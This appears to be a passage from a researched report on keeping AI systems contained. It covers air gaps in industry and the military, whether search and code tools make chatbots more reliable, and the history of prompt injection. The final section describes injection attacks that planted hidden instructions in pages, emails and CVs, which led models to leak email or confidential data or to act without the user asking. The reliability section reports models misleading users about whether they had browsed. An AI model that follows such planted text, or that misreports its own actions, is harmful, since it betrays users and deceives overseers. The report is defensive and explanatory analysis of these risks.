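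The published work supports him. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a consensus that outside constraints on less advanced systems might give people more time, and they named confinement among the most promising medium-term proposals. They wanted software that would make confinement cheap and easy, but feared it would give research teams a false sense of security. The idea had defenders, but hardly anyone was pressing companies to use it on language models. Christiano's belief that a good argument would have stopped WebGPT suggests such pressure might have worked in 2021. By 2023 it would have had to overcome a much larger commercial interest.

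*LLMs as a planning overhang* gives another motive, predicting that people will build agents whatever the risk because machine-learning researchers love making things. This motive fits research projects better than product launches.

Records of what a company considered before it lifted each restriction would be the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. If competition was the main cause, restrictions should have fallen soon after a rival offered the same feature, and staff should have mentioned the rival when they argued for the change. If demand was, they should have fallen where users found them most irritating. The history of OpenAI's network block on executed code seems to fit demand better, since the company relaxed it first for the programmers it hindered most and kept it for other users while competition was fierce. But AI companies were also competing hardest for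 programmers, so competition could explain why they came first. Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause development without adequate safeguards, except when it had a significant lead. That decision points more clearly to competition, though the promise was not about network access.

### How well the forecasts did

Gwern's most accurate prediction was the outcome. Developers across the industry turned systems that answered questions into systems that act. His economic mechanism also holds up well. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved almost every request, which is what he would have expected of people kept in the loop. His claim about intelligence has a more mixed record. Tool use and reinforcement learning improved language models, but the models first became capable by predicting a fixed body of text, which is how he thought a mere tool would learn.

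Sotala and Yampolskiy were right that owners would turn oracles into agents, but they expected the pressure to be greatest where a delay of seconds could lose a battle or a trade. Companies instead gave language models access to search, shopping and office work, where a user can easily wait a minute. The arms race was more between the companies selling the systems than between the people using them. Sotala and Yampolskiy's simpler point, that a free system is more useful than a confined one, explains more of what happened.

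Sotala listed reasons for opening the box without saying which would matter most, so his account of the mechanism is hard to fault. The list has still held up well, with good evidence for both competition and confidence in an AI's weakness. He was also roughly right about start-ups. OpenAI's chatbot unsettled much larger companies, and Microsoft, which had little search market share to lose, put a connected model into its search engine before Google did.

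Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy correctly expected developers to avoid heavy containment. By their definitions, the sandboxes and lists of approved domains that companies adopted are mostly light or medium containment. The burden of containment was clearly one reason, since users worked around even the mild limits of Code Interpreter, but there is less evidence that competition made it intolerable. Their forecast was about containers for testing AGI in the laboratory, so how developers confined their most capable models during evaluation is a more direct test of it than consumer products are.

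## How air gaps wore away in industry and classified computing

Power companies, manufacturers and armies were trying to keep useful computers off outside networks long before there were capable language models to isolate. They had good reasons, and armies could court-martial people who broke the rules. Their experience therefore gives some idea of how long isolation lasts when the people responsible for it want it to last.

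### What reconnected the plants

Power plants and factories run on operational technology, the computers that open valves, drive motors and read sensors. For a long time these computers had little need to communicate with anything outside the plant. Suppliers used their own protocols and data formats, and designers cared more about keeping the machinery running than about security. Some of the equipment stayed in service for 30 years.

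Managers then wanted control computers connected to the office network so they could see production figures, and suppliers wanted remote access so they could diagnose faults without sending an engineer. Control computers that ran ordinary operating systems also needed the same security updates as office machines.

Eric Byres, a controls engineer and security specialist, called the industrial air gap a myth in a 2013 column for Communications of the ACM. After a company disconnects its control network from its business network, he wrote, its engineers still want new control logic from a consultant to correct a flaw that has been stopping production, an urgent Adobe fix for the program in which staff read their manuals, and a recipe from the laboratory that will improve the product. They carry these in on a USB drive or a laptop, or install a modem. Byres argued that such routes are harder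 to manage than the connection they replace and just as easy to infect. He added that Siemens recommended an air gap in a 2011 security notice and withdrew the advice a few months later.

Sean McGurk, who ran the national cybersecurity centre at the Department of Homeland Security, gave the best official count at the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Cybersecurity* hearing (2011). He testified that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, his department had never found a control network that was separate from the company's business network. The two had 11 direct connections on average, and as many as 250 in extreme cases. The danger was already known, because the department had shown in 2007 that an attacker could use a machine's digital protective circuits to destroy large rotating equipment, which can take years to replace.

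McGurk did not explain how the department chose the companies, and they may not have been typical. Some of the business networks may also have had no internet connection, although most business networks have one. Still, a company with 250 connections has almost certainly lost track of them, and probably no one there ever decided to end the plant's isolation.

Byres claimed more broadly that all control systems are connected to the outside world in some way. He counted a USB drive as a connection, which makes the claim true almost by definition. If an air gap means only the absence of a network connection, a plant that allows USB drives can still have an air gap, but it protects the plant less than the owners think. His warning that people neglect a system's other defences when they believe it is isolated is more convincing. He also made an exception for the reactor controls in nuclear plants,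 which he understood to be truly isolated. If he was right, air gaps survived where a failure would do the most harm.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz kept its control computers off the internet, but Stuxnet, a self-spreading program that most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, still reached them. The plant concentrates uranium for nuclear fuel by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. According to The Christian Science Monitor, international inspectors had reported a steady increase in the number of centrifuges, to 8,692 in November 2009. By the following February, Iran had taken about 1,000 of them out of use.

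The link between Stuxnet and the centrifuge losses at Natanz was at first an inference. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, noted that this type of centrifuge often broke, but thought the losses were higher than ordinary failures would explain. Two months later, Dawn reported, they called the attack's effect "significant" but acknowledged that Iran had continued to stockpile enriched uranium. A later report from their institute, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), compared the plant's output of enriched uranium with the amount of uranium fed into its centrifuges. By October 2011 this ratio was about the same as in the summer of 2009, just before the suspected infection. Stuxnet seems to have destroyed more than a tenth of the plant's centrifuges and delayed the programme, but by this measure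 the plant recovered within about two years.

Accounts differ on how the program got in, but in each one somebody carried an object into the plant. The usual story involves a USB drive. SecurityWeek describes a 2024 investigation by the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, in which a source said that a Dutchman who did business in Iran had installed a water pump containing the program. Earlier reports had credited an Iranian engineer working for Dutch intelligence.

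The air gap made the attack harder, since the attackers probably needed help from someone who could get into a guarded nuclear site. Few criminals could arrange that, but a state's intelligence service could. The plant could not have closed this route completely, because it needed pumps and people to install them.

### Agent.btz and the ban on thumb drives

The US military had discovered a similar failure in its own networks in October 2008. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reconstructed the episode from interviews with two dozen officials and others who knew about it. Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) noticed a program on a classified network trying to send signals to its creator. The program, later known as Agent.btz, had infected both the military's secret and top-secret networks, neither of which was connected to the public internet.

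Investigators thought someone in Afghanistan had most likely used a thumb drive at an internet café and then plugged it into a classified computer. Agent.btz copied itself onto any drive plugged into an infected computer, so it spread wherever troops carried files by hand. The investigators collected thousands of drives but never found the first infected one. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, later said that before this "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated", according to CHDS.

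In an article quoted in ITPro's *Infected USB caused biggest US military breach ever*, Lynn also wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had planted the program. Some of the troops who had worked to contain it doubted this. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) described the program as a variant of a fairly harmless three-year-old worm. If those troops were right, the breach is stronger evidence against air gaps, because a program that nobody had aimed at the military still got into its most secret networks.

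The separation may have worked better at keeping data in than at keeping malware out. Officials told Nakashima that they had found no evidence that Agent.btz ever reached its controller or delivered any secrets. The program could search for classified documents but apparently had no way to send them out. A network boundary around a coding agent that can read private files offers the same protection. But Agent.btz was a simple program, and a more capable one might have found another way out.

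In November 2008 the military banned thumb drives and similar media throughout the Defense Department. Many officers in Iraq and Afghanistan had kept drives full of essential information on cords around their necks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked*. These officers had used the drives to download combat images and share reports, and they resented the ban.

The complete ban lasted 15 months. *Military eases thumb drive, flash media bans* (Garamone, 2010) reported that the command responsible for it allowed limited use on 12 February 2010. Units could use only drives that the government had bought and recorded, only for essential operations, and only with equipment that scanned the files. The command's deputy head, Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, said the department had developed safe ways to use the drives. Wired's *Pentagon Lifts Thumb Drive Ban* (2010) quoted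 a cyber defence specialist at the same command who disagreed, saying "Not much changed" and explaining that the command lacked the support to enforce a ban indefinitely. Route Fifty's *DOD lifts ban on USB drives* (2010) also called the ban unpopular and potentially unenforceable.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The scanning equipment existed, but at first units in the field had only a few small kits. The Army kept its own ban until it could meet the new conditions, so the safeguards were evidently not ready everywhere when the command relaxed the rule.

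Ten months later the military again banned removable media on its secret network, this time to stop leaks, because WikiLeaks had published large numbers of documents. The Air Force threatened to court-martial anyone who broke the ban, according to Defense One's *Air Force bans use of removable media, under threat of court martial* (2010). The military had tightened the rule after an infection, loosened it when troops found it too inconvenient, and tightened it again after a leak.

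The organisational response lasted longer. Lynn called the infection a "wake-up call" (Daniel, 2010, *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures*), and it strengthened the case for US Cyber Command, a new military organisation for defending networks and preparing offensive operations. The command needed money and staff, but it did not require every soldier to give up a convenient tool.

### What separation costs its users

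Despite these failures, the military did not connect its classified networks to the internet, and those networks are the clearest case here of separation that largely held. At the 2011 hearing, James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said senior intelligence officials had told him that intruders had penetrated every unclassified system they had seen. His account is weak evidence that the classified networks did better, since officials have reasons to keep quiet about any breaches there, but nothing suggests that intruders could enter those networks as routinely.

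This protection slows work down, because people often have to carry a file between two machines that an ordinary office would connect. According to CBS News, the 2010 order restoring the ban included the caveat that it "could impede timeliness on mission execution", and in a war such delays can be dangerous. But Mauney found that some units had learned to work well without thumb drives, and he expected some commanders not to bring them back.

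Isolated users also wait longer for new software. In May 2024 Microsoft installed a version of GPT-4 on an offline cloud service for US intelligence agencies. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that the company spent 18 months on the project, which included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. The service went live almost 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public, and the agencies still had to test and accredit it. Microsoft said this was the first time a major language model had run fully disconnected from the internet.

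About 10,000 people could in principle use the model, which answered questions and wrote code. It could read files but did not learn from them. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said this kept the model from absorbing secrets in one conversation and revealing them in another. Lampson's rule against memory between calls had the same purpose.

The system resembles the boxed oracle in that it gives answers from inside an isolated network. It also shows that a language model can be worth a lot of money and effort without web access. But the agencies isolated it to protect their documents from outsiders, not to protect themselves from the model. If it had been capable of manipulating people, it could have manipulated the thousands of intelligence staff who used it.

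The isolation held in this case despite rivalry between countries. Sheetal Patel, a CIA official, described a race to use generative AI on intelligence data and said she wanted the United States to win. Commercial pressure encouraged other developers to add connections, but a supplier that wanted this customer had to remove them. Microsoft was not the only company to do so. In June 2025 Anthropic announced models for US national security agencies and said agencies were already using them in classified environments.

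### AI in industrial control systems

Plant owners have used statistical models for years, for instance to predict when a machine will need repair. Language models raise new problems because they can invent facts and often run on a supplier's computers. In December 2025 the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* with the NSA and partners in five other countries.

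The guidance places most language models on the business network, where they can analyse data exported from the plant. Simpler predictive models can run closer to the machinery. The agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. AI should not actively control equipment without a person involved, and if the AI fails, the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies also worry that operators who rely on AI will lose the skills they need to take over.

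The guidance recommends that the plant send data out to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in. In one fictional example, an operator wants 30 days' warning before a generator fails. The AI needs the generator's sensor readings and repair records, but it doesn't need to control the generator. In another example, a similar system has read-only access to the plant's data and recommends when to stop a machine for maintenance. Staff can decide whether to follow the advice.

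This reverses Russell's arrangement for an oracle, in which the AI was isolated. Here the plant is isolated, and the AI may be outside it on a connected office network. A one-way link still limits what a faulty model can do to the machinery, but it doesn't contain the model.

The guidance also describes a new pressure to connect plant networks, because some control equipment now comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise owners to ask whether the supplier can run the AI on site or without a continuous connection, and to insist on being able to switch AI features off. These recommendations are not evidence of what plants do. An owner replacing a part may find that the only suitable model comes with a connection.

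### How far the comparison holds

An industrial company can lose its isolation through a series of individually sensible decisions. Each new connection has an obvious use and a small apparent risk, and the person who approves it may not know about the others. ChatGPT's developers widened its access in a similar way, first letting it read pages, then submit forms, then sign in to accounts. Users also undermined restrictions in both settings. An engineer may carry an update past an air gap, much as Code Interpreter users uploaded missing packages by hand.

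The comparison applies to commercial language models' own access to websites and other software, which grew step by step, but not to their contact with the public, which they had from the start. Plants worked for years without outside connections, so they had some isolation to lose. OpenAI had been selling access to its models over the internet since 2020, and it could not have cut them off from customers without giving up the business.

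The dangers also differ, because an industrial air gap keeps attackers away from machinery, while an AI box is supposed to hold a system that might try to get out. Stuxnet and Agent.btz show that people carry harmful software into isolated systems, but they are poor evidence about whether a capable AI could get out of one. Still, people can often take files out by the same route they use to bring them in.

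Judging by the classified networks, separation lasts when the organisation that benefits from it also controls the connections and accepts the inconvenience. A plant owner gains from a new connection every day and may never suffer an attack. An AI developer is in a similar position with its products, but it has more reason to isolate the computers where it tests dangerous abilities. Those computers are the closest counterpart to an old plant network, because developers intend to keep them off the internet but still need to bring in outside software.

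## Do search and code tools make answers more reliable?

A language model without outside connections has to answer from what it learned in training. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins in 2023, it argued that such connections would make answers more reliable.

"Reliable" can mean that an answer is correct, that the user can check it, or that the model acts safely when it can take actions. Connecting a model to search or code tools can improve one of these while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

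### Why models invent facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them OpenAI researchers, asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traces such made-up answers to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can learn spelling from examples because spelling has patterns, but no pattern connects a person to a birthday. If the text never mentions someone's birthday, the model still learns that a date belongs in a sentence about it and supplies a plausible one.

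To show that this is hard to avoid, the paper compares writing statements with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any text generator can also act as a judge by accepting statements it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the generator's error rate is at least roughly twice the judge's if false statements far outnumber true ones and the generator's probabilities fit its training text reasonably well. Birthdays meet the first condition, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and a judge that has never seen the right date can do little better than guess.

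The paper's rule of thumb is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing from the text. The rule applies only to arbitrary facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) found no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear repeatedly in its training text, or to get systematic matters such as arithmetic wrong.

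In the second stage, developers refine the model and judge it mostly by tests that give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

Developers can remove many false answers without connecting a model to outside tools, by having it decline more questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. But a user who needs an answer gains little when the model declines to give one, and retrieval can help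 in those cases.

### From query to citation

Patrick Lewis and colleagues coined the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in 2020 for a system that combined a text generator with a searchable index of Wikipedia. Current chatbots follow the same basic steps but usually search the live web instead.

Suppose a user asked "Who is the Pope?" in late May 2025, a few weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded Francis. A model whose training text ended earlier would name Francis from memory. With retrieval, the model decides to search, writes a query, receives the text of the pages found, and answers with links to them. Finding the fact in that text is much easier than remembering it.

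Each step can still fail. When journalists put this question to chatbots for EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis in at least one answer. Gemini cited no article and suggested that the user search a broadcaster's website. ChatGPT linked part of its answer to the Wikipedia article about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster whose material the journalists had asked it to use. Copilot found and cited the article about Francis and reported that he had died on 21 April, but still called him the current pope.

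Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search. If a search finds nothing useful, a model that has learned to guess will probably guess.

### Writing a program instead of guessing

A model has enough information to do arithmetic, but it may still calculate incorrectly and write digits that look plausible. In 2022 several research groups had models write the steps for solving a math problem as a short program, then used an ordinary interpreter to run it and calculate the answer.

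Suppose a user asks for the prime factors of 8,051. A model answering from memory may write two numbers of about the right size. A model with a code interpreter can write a program that divides 8,051 by 2, 3, 4 and so on until one leaves no remainder. The program stops at 83 and outputs 83 and 97. If it had found no factor by 89, the number would have been prime, because any number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root. The method works whether or not the number appeared in the training text.

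O'Reilly's *ChatGPT, Now with Plugins* describes a harder test from 2023, which used a 16-digit number made by multiplying two 8-digit primes. ChatGPT correctly said that the number was not prime but gave the wrong factors. Its being right about the first part shows little, since about 97% of 16-digit numbers are not prime. With a plugin that sent the problem to Wolfram's mathematical software, ChatGPT gave the right factors.

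His other tests show how the method can fail. ChatGPT had written a program for a well-known test of whether a number is prime, but the program made many mistakes even after he had fixed the obvious errors. The model also had to recognise when it needed help. Asked to add 123,456,789 and 98,776,543,321, it did not call Wolfram and got the sum wrong. (The answer is 98,900,000,110.)

Later models write better code, but correct code can't fix a calculation that starts from the wrong numbers. In August 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked Google's Gemini how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210. The subtraction is right, and a code interpreter would have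 returned the same number, but the result includes people who arrived on 1 August.

### The same model with and without tools

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for the same models with browsing on and off. This is a fairer test of web access than comparing a new chatbot that has it with an old one that doesn't, because the new model is usually better in other ways too.

The prompts came from two public collections. LongFact contains requests for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, and FActScore contains requests for biographies of notable people. OpenAI had its model o3 list every factual claim in each answer. Another copy of o3 then looked the claims up on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure.

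The error rates below are percentages of claims and come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. Gpt-5-thinking is the slower, more careful version of GPT-5, and o3 and o4-mini are older models.

| Test | gpt-5-thinking, off | gpt-5-thinking, on | o3, off | o3, on | o4-mini, off | o4-mini, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
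| LongFact, concepts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7 | 1.0 | 24.2 | 5.7 | 37.7 | 5.1 |

Browsing helped most with biographies, which are full of the rarely mentioned facts that models tend to invent. It made much less difference to questions about broad concepts, where o4-mini did slightly worse with browsing. This is roughly what Kalai and colleagues' theory would predict.

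Better training helped more than browsing in some comparisons. On all three tests, gpt-5-thinking without the web made fewer errors than o3 with it. OpenAI tested its own models, and the grader also relied on the web, so if the model and the grader both took the same mistake from a web page, it would count as true. That may overstate the benefit of browsing a little, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 37.7% to 5.1%.

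Errors are more common in ordinary use than these tests suggest. OpenAI also graded answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, with browsing available. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows at least one major false claim in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers and 11.6% of those from gpt-5-main, the faster version that handled most questions. The automatic grader agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims, though OpenAI thought the grader was usually right when they disagreed.

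OpenAI also tested what happens when the browser fails. It disabled the tool or made it return error codes, then measured how often answers misled the user about what the model had done or found. The rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. Such an answer could be worse than one from an offline model, because the user may believe the chatbot looked it up.

Tools also improve scores on hard examinations, though modestly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* describes Humanity's Last Exam as 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge, with clear answers that a quick internet search should not reveal. The best model tested at its launch scored 8.3%. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a digest of later results on the test, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. Tools therefore reduced its wrong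 answers by about 18%.

The testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model review the transcripts for copying. They marked answers wrong when copying was confirmed. Without these precautions, a model could score well just by finding the answer key. But the result doesn't separate the effect of search from that of code. Some of the gain may also have come from longer work, since the version with tools could process up to three million tokens, or fragments of text.

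### Errors in news answers and citations

News is a harder test of a connected chatbot, because the facts keep changing and the model has to choose among sources. The question about the Pope came from one of the largest international studies, which the BBC ran with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, according to DW (2025).

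Significant problems appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%.

The 45% could include accurate answers that had no usable source, so it is not a rate of factual error, though readers can easily mistake it for one. *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026) says the chatbots "misrepresented news content 45 percent of the time". The 20% is closer to what most people would mean by a wrong answer, and it is still too high for anyone who relies on a chatbot for news. All four chatbots were within two points of 20%.

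Some errors came from old pages. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. In other cases the model misread an accurate page. Gemini wrote that Donald Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered goods related to fentanyl, but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Models also invented quotations. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. Perplexity, for example, attributed words to Birmingham City Council that the journalists could not find in the cited article or anywhere else.

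The study had no comparison group of chatbots without search, so it can't show whether search helped or hurt. The prompts also asked each chatbot to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder. The journalists worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between December 2024 and mid-2025, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, although the two rounds used somewhat different methods and product versions.

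The EBU report also cites a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, suggesting that search can make models answer too readily. As chatbots adopted live search, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, while false information about the news became more common. A model without search may decline a question about an event more recent than its training data, but a model with search will nearly always find something to summarise, even if the facts are not yet known.

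Tests in 2026 gave mixed results. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a study by the start-up Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain one. In 35% of answers on foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled media. Citing such an outlet is not always a mistake, since it may be a good source for its government's position. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and Anthropic asked to see the underlying data.

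Full Fact had people grade the answers, and its results were more favourable. From mid-July 2026, it asked five chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and did not repeat the main false claims surrounding the more sensitive ones. They often made mistakes when the facts had changed. DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July, and some answers gave a figure for the asylum seekers' allowance that was more than a year out of date.

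In a separate trial that began in February, Full Fact asked chatbots about claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. It did not present this as an error rate, and it had chosen claims that were already misleading people. One Gemini model supported a false statement about King Charles with links to fake news articles. But some chatbots corrected their answers after Full Fact published its own articles, often citing them. The same search tool can introduce or remove an error, depending on which pages exist and which one the model relies on.

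### Which kind of reliability improved

Search access made answers more accurate overall, particularly about obscure or recent facts. Code made calculations more accurate when the model used it and gave it the right numbers. The paired tests are better evidence on this than the news studies, which measure how often chatbots with search fail but not how often the same chatbots would fail without it. The news studies do show that an answer can't be treated as verified just because the chatbot searched for it.

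Citations also made answers easier to check, as WebGPT's developers had hoped, but they help only people who follow them, and only when the link supports the claim. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. BBC research cited in the EBU report found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. OpenAI had suggested in 2023 that references might reduce such overreliance, but there is little sign that they made most users more careful.

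The company that provides a search tool may be responsible for a bad summary, not just the reader or the cited page. Voitl and Roth describe a preliminary ruling of June 2026 in which a Munich court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court found that Google's tool had misinterpreted information on the web and produced new statements of its own.

Connecting models to outside tools gave them more ways to act without making their actions safer, and OpenAI acknowledged at the plugin launch that they might take "harmful or unintended actions". As with coding agents, even reading web pages became riskier once a chatbot could also see private data. OpenAI reduced this risk by restricting the connection. After GPT-5 has used a connection to a private source, such as a user's email, ChatGPT lets it browse only stored copies of web pages, so that it cannot leak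 the contents through a live request.

The developers' reliability argument therefore justified letting models read and calculate, but those need little access. OpenAI's original code interpreter had no internet connection, so a model could calculate correctly inside a sealed sandbox. A stored library like the one behind Facebook's 2021 chatbot could probably have produced much of the improvement on biographies, though questions about recent events would need fresh copies of pages. None of the measured gains in accuracy required a model to submit a form, send a message or spend money.

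## Prompt injection: models hijacked through what they read

A chatbot that searches the web or reads a user's email takes in text written by strangers, any of whom can include instructions for it. Researchers have known since 2022 that language models often follow such instructions. When a model does, the stranger can use whatever access the user has given it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

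When a program asks a model to summarise a web page, it joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into one sequence. The model then predicts what should come next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview. The recruiter regards the CV as data, but the model doesn't separate data from instructions and may follow the hidden one.

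Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a box meant for something like a username. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the username to the database separately, so that the database never runs the username as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can label outside text as data and train a model to give it less authority. This makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the model processes the labels as part of the same input.

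In 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a harmless example in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*. A user who had installed the Expedia plugin asked ChatGPT to open a web page. A browsing plugin fetched the page, and its text went into the model's input. The text included a request to search for flights. The model then output a flight search, which ChatGPT sent to Expedia, although the user had not mentioned travel. No component malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. Rehberger pointed out that a page could just as well include instructions for a shopping plugin to buy bread and bananas.

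### From pranks to a leaked email

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to write something else. GPT-3 followed the instruction, even when he warned it that the text might contain a trick. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem the next day. That week a recruitment start-up launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Twitter users soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

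Willison hoped that developers could fix the problem as they had fixed SQL injection, by giving the model its instructions and its data in separate fields. One version of GPT-3 already had these two fields, and the attack still worked when placed in the data field. By April 2023 he thought the fix would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were designed.

The pranksters were talking to the bot directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker can hijack a model without any contact with the system, by planting instructions in a web page, email or shared code library that somebody else's assistant is likely to read. They called this indirect prompt injection. For instance, Microsoft's Edge browser let Bing Chat read the page the user had open, and Bing followed instructions on the page that the user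 could not see.

Greshake and colleagues compared reading untrusted text to running an untrusted program, and considered which kinds of malware attack an injection could also carry out. An injection might steal private data, direct people to fraudulent sites or make a model give false summaries. It might copy itself into the assistant's memory and persist into later sessions, or spread like a worm by having an email assistant send it to other people. They also noticed that an attacker might only need to state a goal, because the model could work out the details. They demonstrated some of these attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built with GPT-4. Others were predictions about assistants with more autonomy than those of early 2023.

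Within three months Rehberger had confirmed one of the predictions using ChatGPT plugins. The user asked ChatGPT to open a page through WebPilot, a plugin that reads websites. The page contained instructions for the model to fetch the user's latest email through Zapier, summarise it, and add the summary to the attacker's web address. When WebPilot opened that address, the attacker's server received the summary. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration he had seen of private data leaking through plugins. OpenAI had limited its own browser to read-only requests, but such requests were enough for this leak.

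Zapier quickly began asking users to confirm such actions. The confirmation had to come from the logged-in user, since an attacker could otherwise tell ChatGPT to click the confirmation link. OpenAI later withdrew the Chat with Code plugin, which had posted to a user's GitHub account without being asked. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, the plugin broke OpenAI's rule that users must confirm such actions, and other plugins remained vulnerable.

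Umar Iqbal, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner studied the plugin system more methodically that year. They worked out how plugins, users and the platform could each attack the others, then searched OpenAI's store and found plugins that made some of these attacks possible. A developer could put an injection in a plugin's description, which the model read.

In June 2025, the firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw of the same kind, which it called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and place confidential data in the address of an image. The employee's browser would then request the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker. Microsoft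 fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

### Attacks on strangers in 2026

Apart from the pranks on the Twitter bot, these were demonstrations by researchers, and more followed in 2026. The security firm Salt Labs tested Manus, a popular AI agent, by sending it emails with hidden instructions. Manus usually recognised the instructions as malicious and warned its owner. But when the researchers disguised a harmless command in a rarely used encoding, Manus decoded and ran it before giving a warning. Manus has since fixed the flaw, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July. One of their targets was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

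But there is also evidence of people trying prompt injection on strangers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for these attacks.

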